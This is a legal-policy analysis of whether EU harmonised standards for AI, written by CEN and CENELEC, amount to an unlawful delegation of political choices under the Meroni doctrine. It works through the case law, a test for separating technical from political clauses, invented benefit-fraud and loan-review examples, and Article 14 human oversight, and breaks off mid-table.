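Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, the Advocate General in the case, had argued in January 2016 that standards should be treated as acts of the Union. Medzmariashvili sets out his three reasons in *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards*. First, if the Court can interpret a directive, it must also be able to interpret the standards attached to it, or the standards would mean different things in different countries. Second, the Commission controls the drafting through its mandate and gives the finished standard legal effect by citing it. Third, the Union finances and regulates CEN's work on these standards.

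The Advocate General called this a "controlled" legislative delegation to a private body, and counted the right of member states and the European Parliament to lodge formal objections among the controls. Medzmariashvili notes that the Opinion uses the word "delegation" only with "controlled", and takes this as a deliberate attempt to fit standardisation within the case law. Medzmariashvili reads the short-selling case as having relaxed *Meroni*, so that an institution may delegate discretion as long as the courts can review its use. That reading leaves out the fact that ESMA is a public agency, unlike CEN.

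The Court reached the same result as the Advocate General, but for different reasons. It accepted that a body outside the Union had adopted the standard, but found that it could still interpret the text.

### The argument that nothing is delegated

After the judgment, the Commission began to issue citations as formal decisions in the legislative series of the Official Journal and to write more detailed requests for standards. The German economics ministry asked the law firm Redeker whether these changes were necessary. Dingemann and Kottmann (2020), in *Legal Opinion On the European System of Harmonised Standards*, answered that they mostly were not, and gave the fullest defence so far of the view that standards bodies hold no delegated power.

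They read "part of EU law" as settling only the Court's jurisdiction under Article 267, and later rulings give them some support. In 2017 the Court refused to interpret rules that private insurers' bureaux had agreed among themselves, because no EU institution had taken part. A year later it repeated that a standard for testing diesel fuel came from CEN, "an organisation governed by private law", and not from an EU body.

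Dingemann and Kottmann also consider what would follow if harmonised standards were ordinary EU legislation. The Union would have to translate them into all its official languages, give reasons for them and publish them in full, and they would take precedence over conflicting national law. The legislature provided for none of this in Regulation 1025/2012. Before proposing that regulation, the Commission considered an EU agency for standards and rejected the idea because of the cost and the difficulty of finding enough technical experts. The existing system therefore reflects a choice to leave drafting outside the institutions.

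Their third point is that the Commission and the standards bodies cooperate under contracts and jointly agreed guidelines, and that the standards bodies use their right to refuse, as they did on 16 June 2020 with a request for standards on medical devices. An EU agency could hardly decline a task that the legislature had assigned to it. On this view, standards gain legal effect only when the Commission cites them.

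In its reply to the European Ombudsman about the AI standards, the European Commission similarly described standardisation as private, "market driven and consensus-based", and said the technical content is a matter for the standards bodies. It also accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and that it has a "central role" before, during and after the drafting.

This position treats citing a standard as the Commission's own decision, and therefore no delegation, but this requires the Commission to actually decide what the standard contains. Elsewhere in their opinion, Dingemann and Kottmann argue that it does not. On their reading of Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission mainly compares the text with the request and the law, checks that it is complete and consistent, and may not substitute its own technical rules. The Commission likewise says it has no power to interfere with the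 technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. On both accounts, CEN and CENELEC choose the content, and the Commission then gives that choice legal force. The High Authority had a similar role with the scrap levy, which it could approve or refuse but did not calculate.

Dingemann and Kottmann doubt that a delegation, if one had taken place, would respect the Court's limits on giving legislative powers to private bodies. Their defence therefore depends entirely on the argument that none took place.

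### How voluntary the standards are

The claim that nothing is delegated also depends on there being a real choice not to use the standards. The Court examined such a choice in *Fra.bo* (C-171/11, 2012). The DVGW, a German private association, wrote standards for drinking-water equipment and certified products against them. It rejected an Italian firm's test report on copper pipe fittings because it had not approved the firm as a testing laboratory. The Court had to decide whether the Treaty's rules on the free movement of goods, which normally bind states, also bound the DVGW.

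The German state did not finance the association or have decisive influence over its standards, but the Court still held that the rules applied. European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012) sets out the Court's three reasons, which the table compares with the position of a company under the AI Act.

| Reason in *Fra.bo* | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| German law treated products certified by the DVGW as compliant. | Article 40 presumes that a system following a cited standard is compliant. |
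| The alternative, a report by an independent expert, was so slow and expensive that it had little practical use. | Most providers of Annex III systems may assess themselves against the text of the Act. Providers of biometric systems need a notified body. |
| Nearly all German consumers bought certified fittings. | There is no market evidence yet, because the Annex III rules start to apply in December 2027. |

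In *Fra.bo*, the Court concluded that the DVGW "in reality holds the power to regulate the entry into the German market" of copper fittings. The European Law Blog commentary describes this as a fairly clear-cut case of de facto delegation, and raises the question of whether the result would have been the same if expert reports had been easier to obtain. That question matters for AI because a company selling software that sorts CVs can enter the market without following a standard or getting anyone's permission, which the maker of the copper fittings could not do in practice. *Fra.bo* was also a ruling on free movement, and the Court did not consider whether Germany had been entitled to give the DVGW its role.

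Advocate General Laila Medina drew broader conclusions from it in a later case on access to harmonised standards, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission and Others*. Medina (2023) argues that harmonised standards are mandatory in fact, because no rational manufacturer would give up the presumption of conformity and take on the burden of proof. She cites a study commissioned by the Commission, which found the standards "almost obligatory for most economic players", and a 2017 General Court judgment that reached a similar conclusion. Companies also pay for the texts, which they would have little reason to do if the standards were optional in practice.

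One of Medina's examples shows why it is difficult to comply without using the harmonised standard. The EU's toy safety directive prohibits toys that contain substances likely to explode in normal use, but only the harmonised standard lists the substances and quantities allowed in a child's chemistry set. A manufacturer that ignores the standard must work out a safe quantity and defend it. For nickel released from coated items, EU law goes further and requires the use of CEN's test methods, so that standard is literally mandatory.

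No provider of a high-risk AI system has yet had to prove compliance with the Act without a standard, so the cost of doing so is unknown. The Act's wording suggests that it will be high. Without the logging standard, for example, a provider has to decide for itself which events to log to make its system traceable enough. Dingemann and Kottmann defend the voluntary model by arguing that the essential requirements in most product laws are precise enough to apply directly. They contrast these laws with construction law, under which the legislature regulated buildings and the standards had to supply the requirements for each product. The Act's duty to log events to a degree "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system" looks more like construction law.

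The legislators' conduct supports the same conclusion, since missing standards would have been a weak reason to postpone the high-risk rules if companies could easily comply without standards. This evidence is limited, however, because under the Commission's original proposal, guidelines or common specifications could also have started the countdown to the rules taking effect. Companies were therefore thought to need detailed instructions, but not necessarily from a private body.

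Proof that standards are hard to avoid does not settle whether power has been delegated. A steelmaker in 1956 had to pay the scrap levy, while an AI company has a legal alternative to following a standard, even if an expensive one. This difference matters most under *Romano* and less under *Meroni*, because a text can contain choices that belong to a public institution even if nobody has to follow it. In *James Elliott* the Court treated the legal alternative as irrelevant to whether a standard has legal effects, so voluntariness alone is unlikely to persuade it that no power has been delegated.

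### The argument for a lawful delegation under Commission control

Medina's Opinion develops the idea of controlled delegation further than Campos Sánchez-Bordona did. In Medina's view, the Commission itself adopts the harmonised standard, or at least shares responsibility for adopting it, and the standards bodies only prepare the text with limited discretion. The process starts when the Commission issues a request, usually with detailed criteria, and ends when it cites the standard. Member states vote on the request under the same procedure they use for the Commission's own implementing measures. The Commission also provides up to 35% of CEN's budget. Its handbook on standardisation, the *Vademecum*, calls the assessment of whether a standard meets the request "a political responsibility" that a standards body cannot carry out on the Commission's behalf.

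According to Medina, the Commission may delegate only technical tasks to the standards bodies and must not give them any political discretion. Medina also notes that in 2016 the Court did not decide whether the Commission's control is enough to transfer final responsibility from the standards bodies to the Commission.

In March 2024, in the case in which Medina had advised, the Grand Chamber annulled the Commission's refusal to release the standards. It confirmed that cited standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, but it did not adopt the proposal to treat the Commission as their author. Three months later, in *Commission v SRB*, it held that once the Commission has endorsed a bank resolution scheme, it is legally responsible for the whole scheme. If the same reasoning applied to the citation of standards, the Commission would have to defend in court every clause it had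 approved.

The Commission also has less control over the content of standards than over bank resolution schemes, which the Board must change when the Commission objects. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, restrict the citation or ask for changes, but the standards body decides whether and how to redraft. Harmonised standards also contain no statement of reasons, as Dingemann and Kottmann point out, so the Commission has none to adopt when it cites them. The lack of reasons was one of the grounds for annulment in *Meroni*.

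The controlled-delegation argument is strongest where the Commission has already made the important choices in its request. The mandate for crushed rock, for example, named the products and the characteristics to test, and CEN supplied methods and limit values. The argument weakens as requests become more general, because the Commission has less to check the result against.

### The argument that the delegation is unlawful

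The case against the system begins with the same facts. A private association writes rules, the Commission gives them legal effect, and companies have strong reasons to follow them. As a private body, CEN can receive only the clearly defined executive powers that *Meroni* allows. Yet even a safety standard for a physical product requires a judgement about how much risk to accept when the evidence is uncertain. Standards under the AI Act require broader judgements, because they deal with discrimination, privacy and the treatment of people who apply for jobs or loans.

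Critics add that the system faces a dilemma. If the courts cannot review standards, private bodies are making rules without judicial control, which *Meroni* forbids. If the courts can review them, they are treating the standards bodies as rule-makers, and must then ask whether the Union was allowed to give them that role. Before *James Elliott*, Schepel had already argued in *Harmonized Standards in EU Law* that *Fra.bo* and Regulation 1025/2012 together exposed harmonised standards to challenge by any manufacturer whose products they exclude, although neither the Court nor the legislature had planned such a radical change.

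The second half of the dilemma is less severe than it looks, because a court that reviews a standard may find that it contains only technical detail, which a private body is allowed to supply. In the *Stichting* case, the Grand Chamber upheld a directive that required cigarette emissions to be measured with test methods from ISO, the international standards organisation. It held that the legislature did not have to write technical details into the directive. The ruling makes it hard to argue that every reference to a private standard is an unlawful delegation. It gives much less guidance on a standard that sets how far a person must be able to override a machine.

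National courts could also object to delegation. In a 2019 judgment on the banking union, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said that transferring powers to bodies outside the EU treaties raises "not inconsiderable concerns". It said such transfers must remain narrow exceptions and need special safeguards for democratic legitimacy. Dingemann and Kottmann cite the judgment as a reason not to classify standards as EU legislation. The judgment concerned public agencies. A German court that found a delegation to CEN would have more reason for concern, because a private association is further from democratic control.

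Few of the system's critics want to abolish it. *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation* (Micklitz, 2023), a study for two European consumer organisations, assumes that there is no viable alternative to technical standards and that writing them requires the AI industry's expertise. It proposes "red lines" on what standards may cover and an amended law on standardisation. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group behind the complaint to the Ombudsman, also argues from *James Elliott* that the process must meet rule-of-law requirements. It asks the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. Palumbo's criteria for what only the legislature may decide provide a stronger basis for finding the system unlawful, although Palumbo did not apply them to harmonised standards.

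### What the case law supports

The judgments fit controlled delegation best, although the Court has never applied that term to standards. In *James Elliott* it relied on both the standard's legal effects and the Commission's control over its development. If CEN's work had been purely private, the Court would have had no reason to describe that control in such detail. If the judges had thought the arrangement unlawful, they could have said so, although a contract dispute gave them little occasion to do so.

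A cited standard is firmly established as part of EU law, despite its private origin and voluntary status. There is weaker support for the claim that the Commission is responsible for the standard's content. Two Advocates General have made that claim, and the Court has neither accepted nor rejected it. No judgment has approved delegating a political choice to a standards body. The decided cases involved crushed rock, copper fittings, diesel fuel and cigarettes, and the disputes were about sulphur, test reports and measurement. The Court has not yet had to consider a standard that determines how a fundamental right is protected.

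The Commission could still argue in court that it delegated nothing, so *Meroni* does not apply. To win, it would have to show that it made the disputed choice itself, either in its request or when it assessed the standard. It would need much the same evidence to show that it had controlled a delegation. Someone assessing an AI standard therefore loses little by assuming that power was delegated and asking which choices JTC 21 made and which the Act or the request had already settled.

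## Separating technical from political choices in a standard

Under the *Meroni* doctrine, a private body may supply technical detail but may not make political choices, and a single AI standard can contain both. The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, covers definitions, test plans, staff competence and the process for deciding which risks are acceptable in about 70 pages. To judge whether such a document stays within the limits, a reader has to separate technical detail from political choices clause by clause.

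### Four questions for each clause

Many clauses contain several decisions. For example, a hypothetical clause might read, "The system shall wrongly flag no more than 1% of honest applicants, measured on at least 10,000 of them." Its drafters have decided which error to measure, how many people to test and how many errors to tolerate. The reader should ask four questions about each decision separately.

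1. Could evidence settle it? Imagine two competent people who agree on every fact. If they could still reasonably disagree, more evidence will not help. Statistics can settle the sample size. If the true error rate is 1%, about 95 out of 100 tests on 10,000 honest applicants will give a result between 0.8% and 1.2%. But no test can show that 1% is the right limit.
2. Does it weigh one group's interests against another's? The reader can imagine doubling or halving the number and list who would gain and who would lose.
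3. Does it set how far someone may limit a fundamental right, such as data protection or non-discrimination? If the interference is serious, neither a standards body nor the Commission may make the choice, on Palumbo's reading of the case law.
4. Does the Act already give the answer? For remote biometric identification, Article 12 lists what the logs must record as a minimum, including the start and end of each use and the database searched. A clause that follows this list makes no new choice. Words such as "appropriate" or "acceptable" do not give an answer.

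A decision is technical if evidence can settle it. If the Act has settled a decision, the reader only has to check that the clause follows the Act. A decision is political if neither evidence nor the Act settles it and it weighs interests or limits a right. If a clause leaves a political decision to the provider, the reader should record who decides. A private body can freely make the remaining decisions, such as the order of fields in a log file, because they affect nobody's interests.

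No court has adopted these questions as a test. They build on Palumbo's criteria and on the Court's 2024 description of broad discretion as the power to reconcile conflicting objectives.

### Five clauses sorted

The table applies the questions to five kinds of clause. The risk acceptability clause comes from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228. The logging clause comes from the draft prEN 18229-1. The other three are invented.

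| Clause | Could evidence settle it? | Whose interests does it weigh? | Does it limit a right? | Does the Act give the answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptability: the provider must set criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard sets no level | No. Evidence shows how likely and how severe a harm is, not how much of it to accept | The provider and its customers against people exposed to the harm | Yes, if the harm is to a right | No. Article 9 requires a remaining risk that is "acceptable" | Political choice, left to the provider |
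| Accuracy: the system may wrongly flag at most 1% of honest applicants | Only whether a system meets the limit | Honest applicants against those who pay for fraud | Possibly, depending on what happens to people it flags | No. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy | Political choice, made by the standards body |
| Bias metric: compare groups by the share of honest people wrongly flagged | No. Evidence gives the result for each metric, not which one matters | One group against another | Yes, non-discrimination | No. Article 10 requires measures against bias but names no metric | Political choice, made by the standards body |
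| Logging: keep logs until irreversible harm can be identified and attributed | Partly. Evidence shows how long harms take to appear | Injured people against people whose data are in the logs | Yes, data protection | Partly. Article 19 sets a minimum of six months | Mixed. Very long storage needs a public decision |
| Test method: measure errors on cases not used in training and report the margin of error | Yes | Hardly anyone's | No | No, but it does not need to | Technical |

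Test results can depend on the test conditions, as the *Dyson* case on testing vacuum cleaners with empty dust containers showed. In an AI standard, one such condition is the make-up of the test sample. If a clause allows a sample with very few disabled people, a system can often fail for disabled people and still pass the test.

### An invented example: benefit fraud

A public authority receives 100,000 benefit claims, each from a different person; 1,000 are fraudulent and the rest are honest. Software gives each claim a risk score, and staff investigate every claim that scores above a threshold. They investigate more claims if the threshold is lower.

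| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims caught | 900 (90%) | 700 (70%) |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 100 | 300 |
| Honest people wrongly flagged | 4,950 (5%) | 990 (1%) |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 900 of 5,850 (15%) | 700 of 1,690 (41%) |
| Share of all claims sorted correctly | 94.95% | 98.71% |

Every figure in this table is a measurement. Two testers with the same data and the same definition of fraud should get the same figures, and a standard can specify the method. The choice of figure still matters, though. Software that flagged nobody would sort 99% of claims correctly, more than at either threshold, but would catch no fraud.

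Choosing the threshold is a different kind of decision. The lower threshold catches 200 more frauds than the higher one but wrongly flags 3,960 more honest people, about 20 for each extra fraud. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on what happens to the people flagged. A clerk might spend ten minutes checking a file, or the authority might stop someone's rent money for two months.

No test can settle which threshold is better, because that depends on how much weight the authority gives to the worry and delay that investigations cause honest people. Suppose each undetected fraud costs the authority €2,000 and each investigation €50. The lower threshold then saves €400,000 and requires 4,160 more investigations, which cost €208,000, so the authority is €192,000 better off. But 3,960 of those investigations are of honest people. If the harm to each of them is worth more than about €48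 (€192,000 divided by 3,960), the higher threshold is better.

A standard could require the provider to report both kinds of error at several thresholds, which is a technical rule. It could instead cap the share of people wrongly flagged at 1%, and CEN and CENELEC would then have ruled out the lower threshold for every provider that wants the presumption of conformity. Or it could require the provider to choose a suitable threshold and record the reasons, but then a software company might make the choice for the authority that pays the benefits.

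Bias metrics raise a similar problem. Suppose people under 40 submit half the claims, including 800 fraudulent ones, and older people submit the other half, including 200 fraudulent ones. At the higher threshold the software catches 70% of the frauds in each group and wrongly flags 1% of the honest people in each, so by these measures it treats the groups alike. But of the 1,052 younger people it flags, 560 (53%) have committed fraud, compared with 140 of the 638 older people (22%). An older person under investigation is therefore much more likely to be innocent. The authority could even out these shares by using a different threshold for each group, but it would then wrongly flag honest people at different rates. As long as the groups differ in how often they commit fraud, no imperfect system can equalise all these measures.

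Gornet and Maxwell, in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, give the example of COMPAS, software used in the United States to predict reoffending, which was unfair to African Americans by one measure and fair by another. They find a similar problem in measures that the US standards institute NIST has listed for face recognition. Some compare the groups with the highest and lowest error rates, and a slight change in the test can alter the result completely. Others use an average, which is more stable but can hide a high error rate in one group. For example, a system with error rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 9% in four groups has the same average as one with 3% in each. Evidence can show which measure is more stable, but not whether that stability justifies overlooking the group with the 9% error rate.

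### A conflict in the Commission's checklist

The European Commission assesses AI standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. According to the Commission's summary of the criteria in its reply to the Ombudsman, a standard should not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably. It should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.

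Where the Act is vague, drafters can hardly meet all these criteria at once. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If drafters copy the word, they repeat the law and leave providers to decide what it means. If they write "at most 1% wrongly flagged", they leave no room for arbitrary choices, but they have interpreted "appropriate". They could instead require each provider to set its own limit and give reasons, which avoids interpreting the law. But two providers with identical systems could then set different limits and both comply, and an assessor could verify little more than the paperwork.

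The conflict disappears when legislators have already made the political choice. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cites the EU law on watercraft, which sets maximum noise levels in decibels, so the standard only has to explain how to measure the noise. The AI Act gives no such figures for accuracy or bias, so the demand that standards leave no room for arbitrary choices pushes drafters to set the figures themselves.

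In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts against the checklist and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems. The Commission did not specify in its reply whether the drafts were too vague or too detailed. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis that includes interviews with JTC 21 experts, suggests that they were too vague, because standards bodies write in general terms to avoid hard choices. If so, the Commission is asking for more detail, and so asking private bodies to make more of those choices.

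However, the Commission does not apply the checklist mechanically. Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product and not the company's competence or resources, but the Commission cited EN 18286, which deals entirely with the internal procedures that Article 17 requires of a company. It could be equally flexible about a clause that leaves out a number because choosing the number would be a political decision.

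### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

A definition can also contain a political choice if it determines whose losses count. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, could satisfy Article 17 of the Act. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system, and ruled the standard unsuitable. The Commission did not explain the differences in its reply, but they probably reflect the Joint Research Centre's distinction between risks to an organisation and risks to the people affected.

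In the benefits example, an authority concerned with risks to itself might treat the 4,950 wrongly flagged people as a source of complaints, lawsuits and bad press. If few of them complained, it would record low risk. Under Article 3 of the Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so harm to claimants counts whether or not they complain. CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft uses the same two components, and its scope excludes risks faced by organisations. The Act had already defined risk, and adopting the international standard would have replaced that definition with a different one.

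### The debate over value choices

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, call the political choices in a standard "hard normative questions". Answering one means adopting a particular interpretation of a contested concept, such as equality or dignity, or fixing an acceptable trade-off between competing interests. They doubt that standards bodies have the legitimacy to do this, since technical committees tend to exclude the public and people without technical expertise. They also doubt that committees would agree. A 52-member expert group on AI ethics set up by the Commission worked for nine months and could not agree on uses of AI to rule out.

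On political questions, standards bodies have usually looked for an existing consensus, often in laws and treaties. When ISO began work on social responsibility, its consumer committee wanted a standard that companies could be certified against. A more diverse advisory group, including unions, environmental groups and developing countries, recommended leaving out issues that only politics can resolve. The resulting standard, ISO 26000, contains guidance but no requirements. ISO's later technical report on AI bias describes metrics but leaves fairness undefined, and ISO/IEC 42001 leaves each organisation to set its own requirements for data quality. CEN and CENELEC cannot easily limit themselves to guidance, because a standard under the AI Act must contain requirements that a provider can meet.

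Laux and colleagues warn that vague standards would let providers set their own trade-offs and still benefit from the presumption of conformity. They propose "ethical disclosure by default", under which standards would require a minimum set of tests, documents and public reports. People closer to each use, including regulators, courts, affected individuals and organisations that use the system, would then decide what is acceptable. In the benefits example, the provider would publish the error figures and the authority would choose the threshold. Leaving that choice to the user of the system suits an authority that answers to elected politicians better than a bank with its own interest in the outcome. The proposal also has a constitutional weakness, because a standards body that imposed new duties of public disclosure would itself be weighing transparency against trade secrets. Laux and colleagues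 acknowledge that their proposal would go beyond the duties in the draft Act they were discussing.

Gornet and Maxwell similarly argue that standards may define metrics, methods and processes, but not decide which risks are acceptable, how much unfairness to tolerate or how to trade fairness against performance. Thresholds are common in product safety, such as for fire resistance, but they are much harder to set for AI, whose behaviour depends heavily on its data and context. A threshold for unfairness would also amount to a permitted level of discrimination. They argue that regulators and judges should decide these matters case by case.

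Their line between technical and political choices is clear for thresholds but less clear for metrics, since they accept that a technical formula for fairness can hide a choice that lawmakers or judges would normally make. They suggest that a standard could list all the measures in the literature, but they expect providers to pick the most flattering one. Requiring providers to report every listed measure would largely prevent this.

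Galvagna's paper directs its criticism more at the legislators. The Commission itself gives setting the maximum exposure to a hazard as an example of a political choice that lawmakers must make. The draft Act instead used the terms "acceptable" risk and "appropriate" accuracy, and the final Act kept both words. Technical expertise cannot supply the missing limits because risks to fundamental rights, unlike noise, have no agreed unit of measurement. Galvagna concludes that the Act "effectively delegates political decisions" to the standards bodies. The paper also reports, based on only a small number of interviews, that JTC 21 tends to avoid questions of human rights law.

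In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge (2026) also regard the acceptable amount of remaining bias as an ethical question beyond the standards bodies' expertise. Gornet proposes writing standards for specific uses of AI, because a text covering every high-risk system is bound to be vague. That would help providers, but it would also make the political choices harder to avoid. A standard for benefit-fraud software would have to either set a threshold for remaining bias or openly leave that decision to someone else.

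### Whether the objection proves too much

Defenders of the system can answer that every safety standard contains value judgments. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* gives the example of ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots that rests on the ethical principle that such robots must be safe. Many other standards don't state their principles. If a value judgment were enough to make a standard unlawful, much of the system built since 1985 would be unlawful, including the limits on chemicals in children's chemistry sets. Nothing in the Court's rulings on standards suggests that result.

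This is a good reply to anyone who wants value-free AI standards, but the limits on delegation still apply. Almost everyone agrees that a care robot should not injure its user, but people disagree about how many honest claimants to investigate for each fraud, and the harms and benefits fall on different people. The difference is one of degree, though, because a fire-resistance limit also involves weighing manufacturers' costs against users' safety. Applying the four questions strictly would reveal political choices in some ordinary product standards too.

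Another defence is that procedural standards avoid the hardest choices. The clearest example is the risk management draft, which requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". CEN and CENELEC therefore set no level themselves, and Article 9 of the Act already calls for a judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is probably their best defence under *Meroni*, because the body that drafts the standard does not hold the discretion.

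The choice still has to be made, and *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) points out that it then falls to developers and providers, mostly private companies. If the Commission cites the standard, an authority that disagrees with a provider's criteria will also have to overcome the presumption of conformity. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, takes a more favourable view, arguing that standards should deal with fundamental rights because they can teach engineers what those rights require, and that this does not mean the legislature has stopped defending them. That argument is convincing for guidance, but weaker for a requirement that determines whether a company is presumed to comply.

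A procedure can also influence the result. In the risk management draft, clause 4.4 covers how providers set their criteria, and the introduction says they are expected to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If a clause let providers treat the error rates of competing products as acceptable, current industry practice would become the legal benchmark even if no one wrote down a number. The draft's advice on criteria for interferences with fundamental rights is in an annex marked "informative", so it is not binding. When classifying a procedural standard as technical or political, a reader should therefore check what evidence a provider may rely on, whom it must consult and whether it must count harm to people outside the company.

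## Worked example: how strict human oversight must be

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. A lender can say it has human oversight whether its staff recheck every loan its software refuses or only a few a month. Rechecking every refusal costs far more in salaries, while occasional checks leave more people wrongly refused. A standard that sets how much checking is enough therefore affects both lenders and applicants, even if it reads like an engineering document.

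### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty but does not seem to have changed its wording, since the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, consolidated on 27 July 2026, shows no amendments.

Paragraph 1 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use, with suitable interface tools, so a provider cannot sell a high-risk system that nobody can supervise. The paragraph gives no measure of effectiveness, such as the share of errors a reviewer should catch.

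Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. Taken alone, "minimise" sets no limit on how much oversight is required, because one more reviewer will often catch one more error.

Paragraph 3 sets the limit by requiring oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Under these factors, software that refuses loans by itself clearly needs closer oversight than software that only sorts files for a clerk, but the legislature did not specify how much closer. The provider may build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

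Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

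All five are abilities, which a system can provide even if people rarely use them. A lender's staff, for example, could have an override button but hardly ever have time to press it. The duty on automation bias is also weaker than many summaries suggest. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrotechnical association, lists "prevention of automation bias", but the Act only requires the provider to enable people to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers.

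Paragraph 5 is much more precise. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Parliament and the Council thus decided which matches need checking, the minimum number of people who must check them, and when. They also provided that the two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law treats it as disproportionate, and a standards body cannot add another exception.

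According to VDE's summary, Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, follow the provider's instructions for use, and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise. The Act does not specify how many people they must assign.

### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) contains two sentences specifically on human oversight. They require CEN and CENELEC to write specifications for it that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 14. The request sets no minimum level of oversight and names no uses in which a person must check a decision before it takes effect. The mandate for crushed rock in *James Elliott* at least specified which characteristics of each product the standard had to cover.

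The Commission may have meant to ask for more. According to the general part of the request, sections 2.5, on oversight, and 2.6, on accuracy, will contain requirements for sector-specific specifications. Section 2.6 does include a requirement for accuracy metrics specific to certain systems, where justified, but section 2.5 includes no similar requirement.

Under the general instructions, the standards must also offer a range of technical solutions that a manufacturer can assess for its own system, and must include objectively verifiable criteria where applicable. CEN and CENELEC must also gather expertise on fundamental rights and data protection. These instructions include no guidance on how to weigh missed errors against the cost of paying reviewers.

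### The draft standard

The draft on oversight is now prEN 18229-3, which JTC 21 split off from the combined draft, prEN 18229-1. JTC 21's experts had until 4 January 2026 to contest the editor's answers to their comments on the combined draft. According to ETUC, their working group reviewed their objections on 7 and 9 January and then sent the text to the Commission. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry, lists Part 3 as a separate project from 11 March, under the title "Transparency and human oversight". It now covers only human oversight.

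The German enquiry on the draft closed on 7 October 2026. The draft gives no presumption of conformity yet because it has not been cited in the Official Journal. Even so, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), listed the older combined draft among the relevant technical references in its guide to human oversight, issued for use until the standards are ready.

The draft runs to 29 pages. DIN sells it from €105.20 and publishes the table of contents free of charge. The headings in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) cover:

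- risk scenarios, the timeframe for a reaction, overloaded reviewers, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible (clause 5.2)
- three categories of measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring (5.3)
- measures that the deployer carries out, including limitations on residual risk, the risk that remains after other measures (5.4)
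- awareness of automation bias, and testing for it (5.5)
- functions to disregard, override or reverse an output and to reach a safe state (5.7)
- biometric identification, including a technical block on outputs that nobody has reviewed and safeguards for the independence of reviewers (5.8)

The headings alone do not show whether any clause contains a number, but a general minimum, such as ten minutes per case, is unlikely. The scope of BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* is "not specific to any particular sector", so it has to work for exam scoring, credit and lifts. Clause 5.2.3, on the "selection and documentation of measures", suggests that the provider chooses how strict oversight will be and records the choice. VDE expects the standard to cover the competence that a deployer's staff need, as part of the instructions for use.

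National members who want a stricter text may have to wait for the next version of the standard. If the draft passes its enquiry and skips the formal vote, as the October 2025 package allows, CEN-CENELEC will not address comments from the enquiry until then. A comment asking for review before a decision, for example, would not change the first published version.

### Five choices that make oversight strict or lax

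Providers and deployers can formally satisfy much of Article 14 and still provide very different levels of protection. Most of the difference comes from five choices.

If a person checks each refusal before the lender sends it, every applicant waits longer, but the reviewer can catch mistakes before they reach applicants. If the check comes afterwards, good customers get faster service, but wrongly refused applicants bear the consequences until someone corrects the mistake. Two of the draft's three categories, alerts and continuous monitoring, allow intervention during operation, but no heading outside the biometric clause refers to approval of each decision.

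Human reviewers can look at every case, a random sample or only cases that trigger an alert. A sample can reveal that a system makes too many mistakes, but it doesn't help a wrongly refused applicant whose case is outside the sample.

**How long they have.** Two minutes may be enough to notice a mistyped income. It is rarely enough to phone an employer.

Human oversight depends partly on who the overseers are and whether they can overrule the system. A junior employee has less real power to overrule it if they must justify every override to a manager than if they must justify every agreement with the system, even if the button they press is the same.

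**When the system must stop.** A lender could halt its software after one serious error, or after the error rate has stayed above a limit for a month. Stopping early protects applicants from further errors but denies quick loans to people the software would have approved correctly.

### An invented example: a thousand refusals a day

A lender's software refuses 1,000 loan applications a day. Of these, 80 are wrong because the applicant met the lender's own criteria. Reviewers work eight hours a day and look at every refusal before it goes out. For simplicity, we assume they never reverse a correct refusal.

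| | Five reviewers | 21 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 2.4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Staff hours per day | 40 | 168 |
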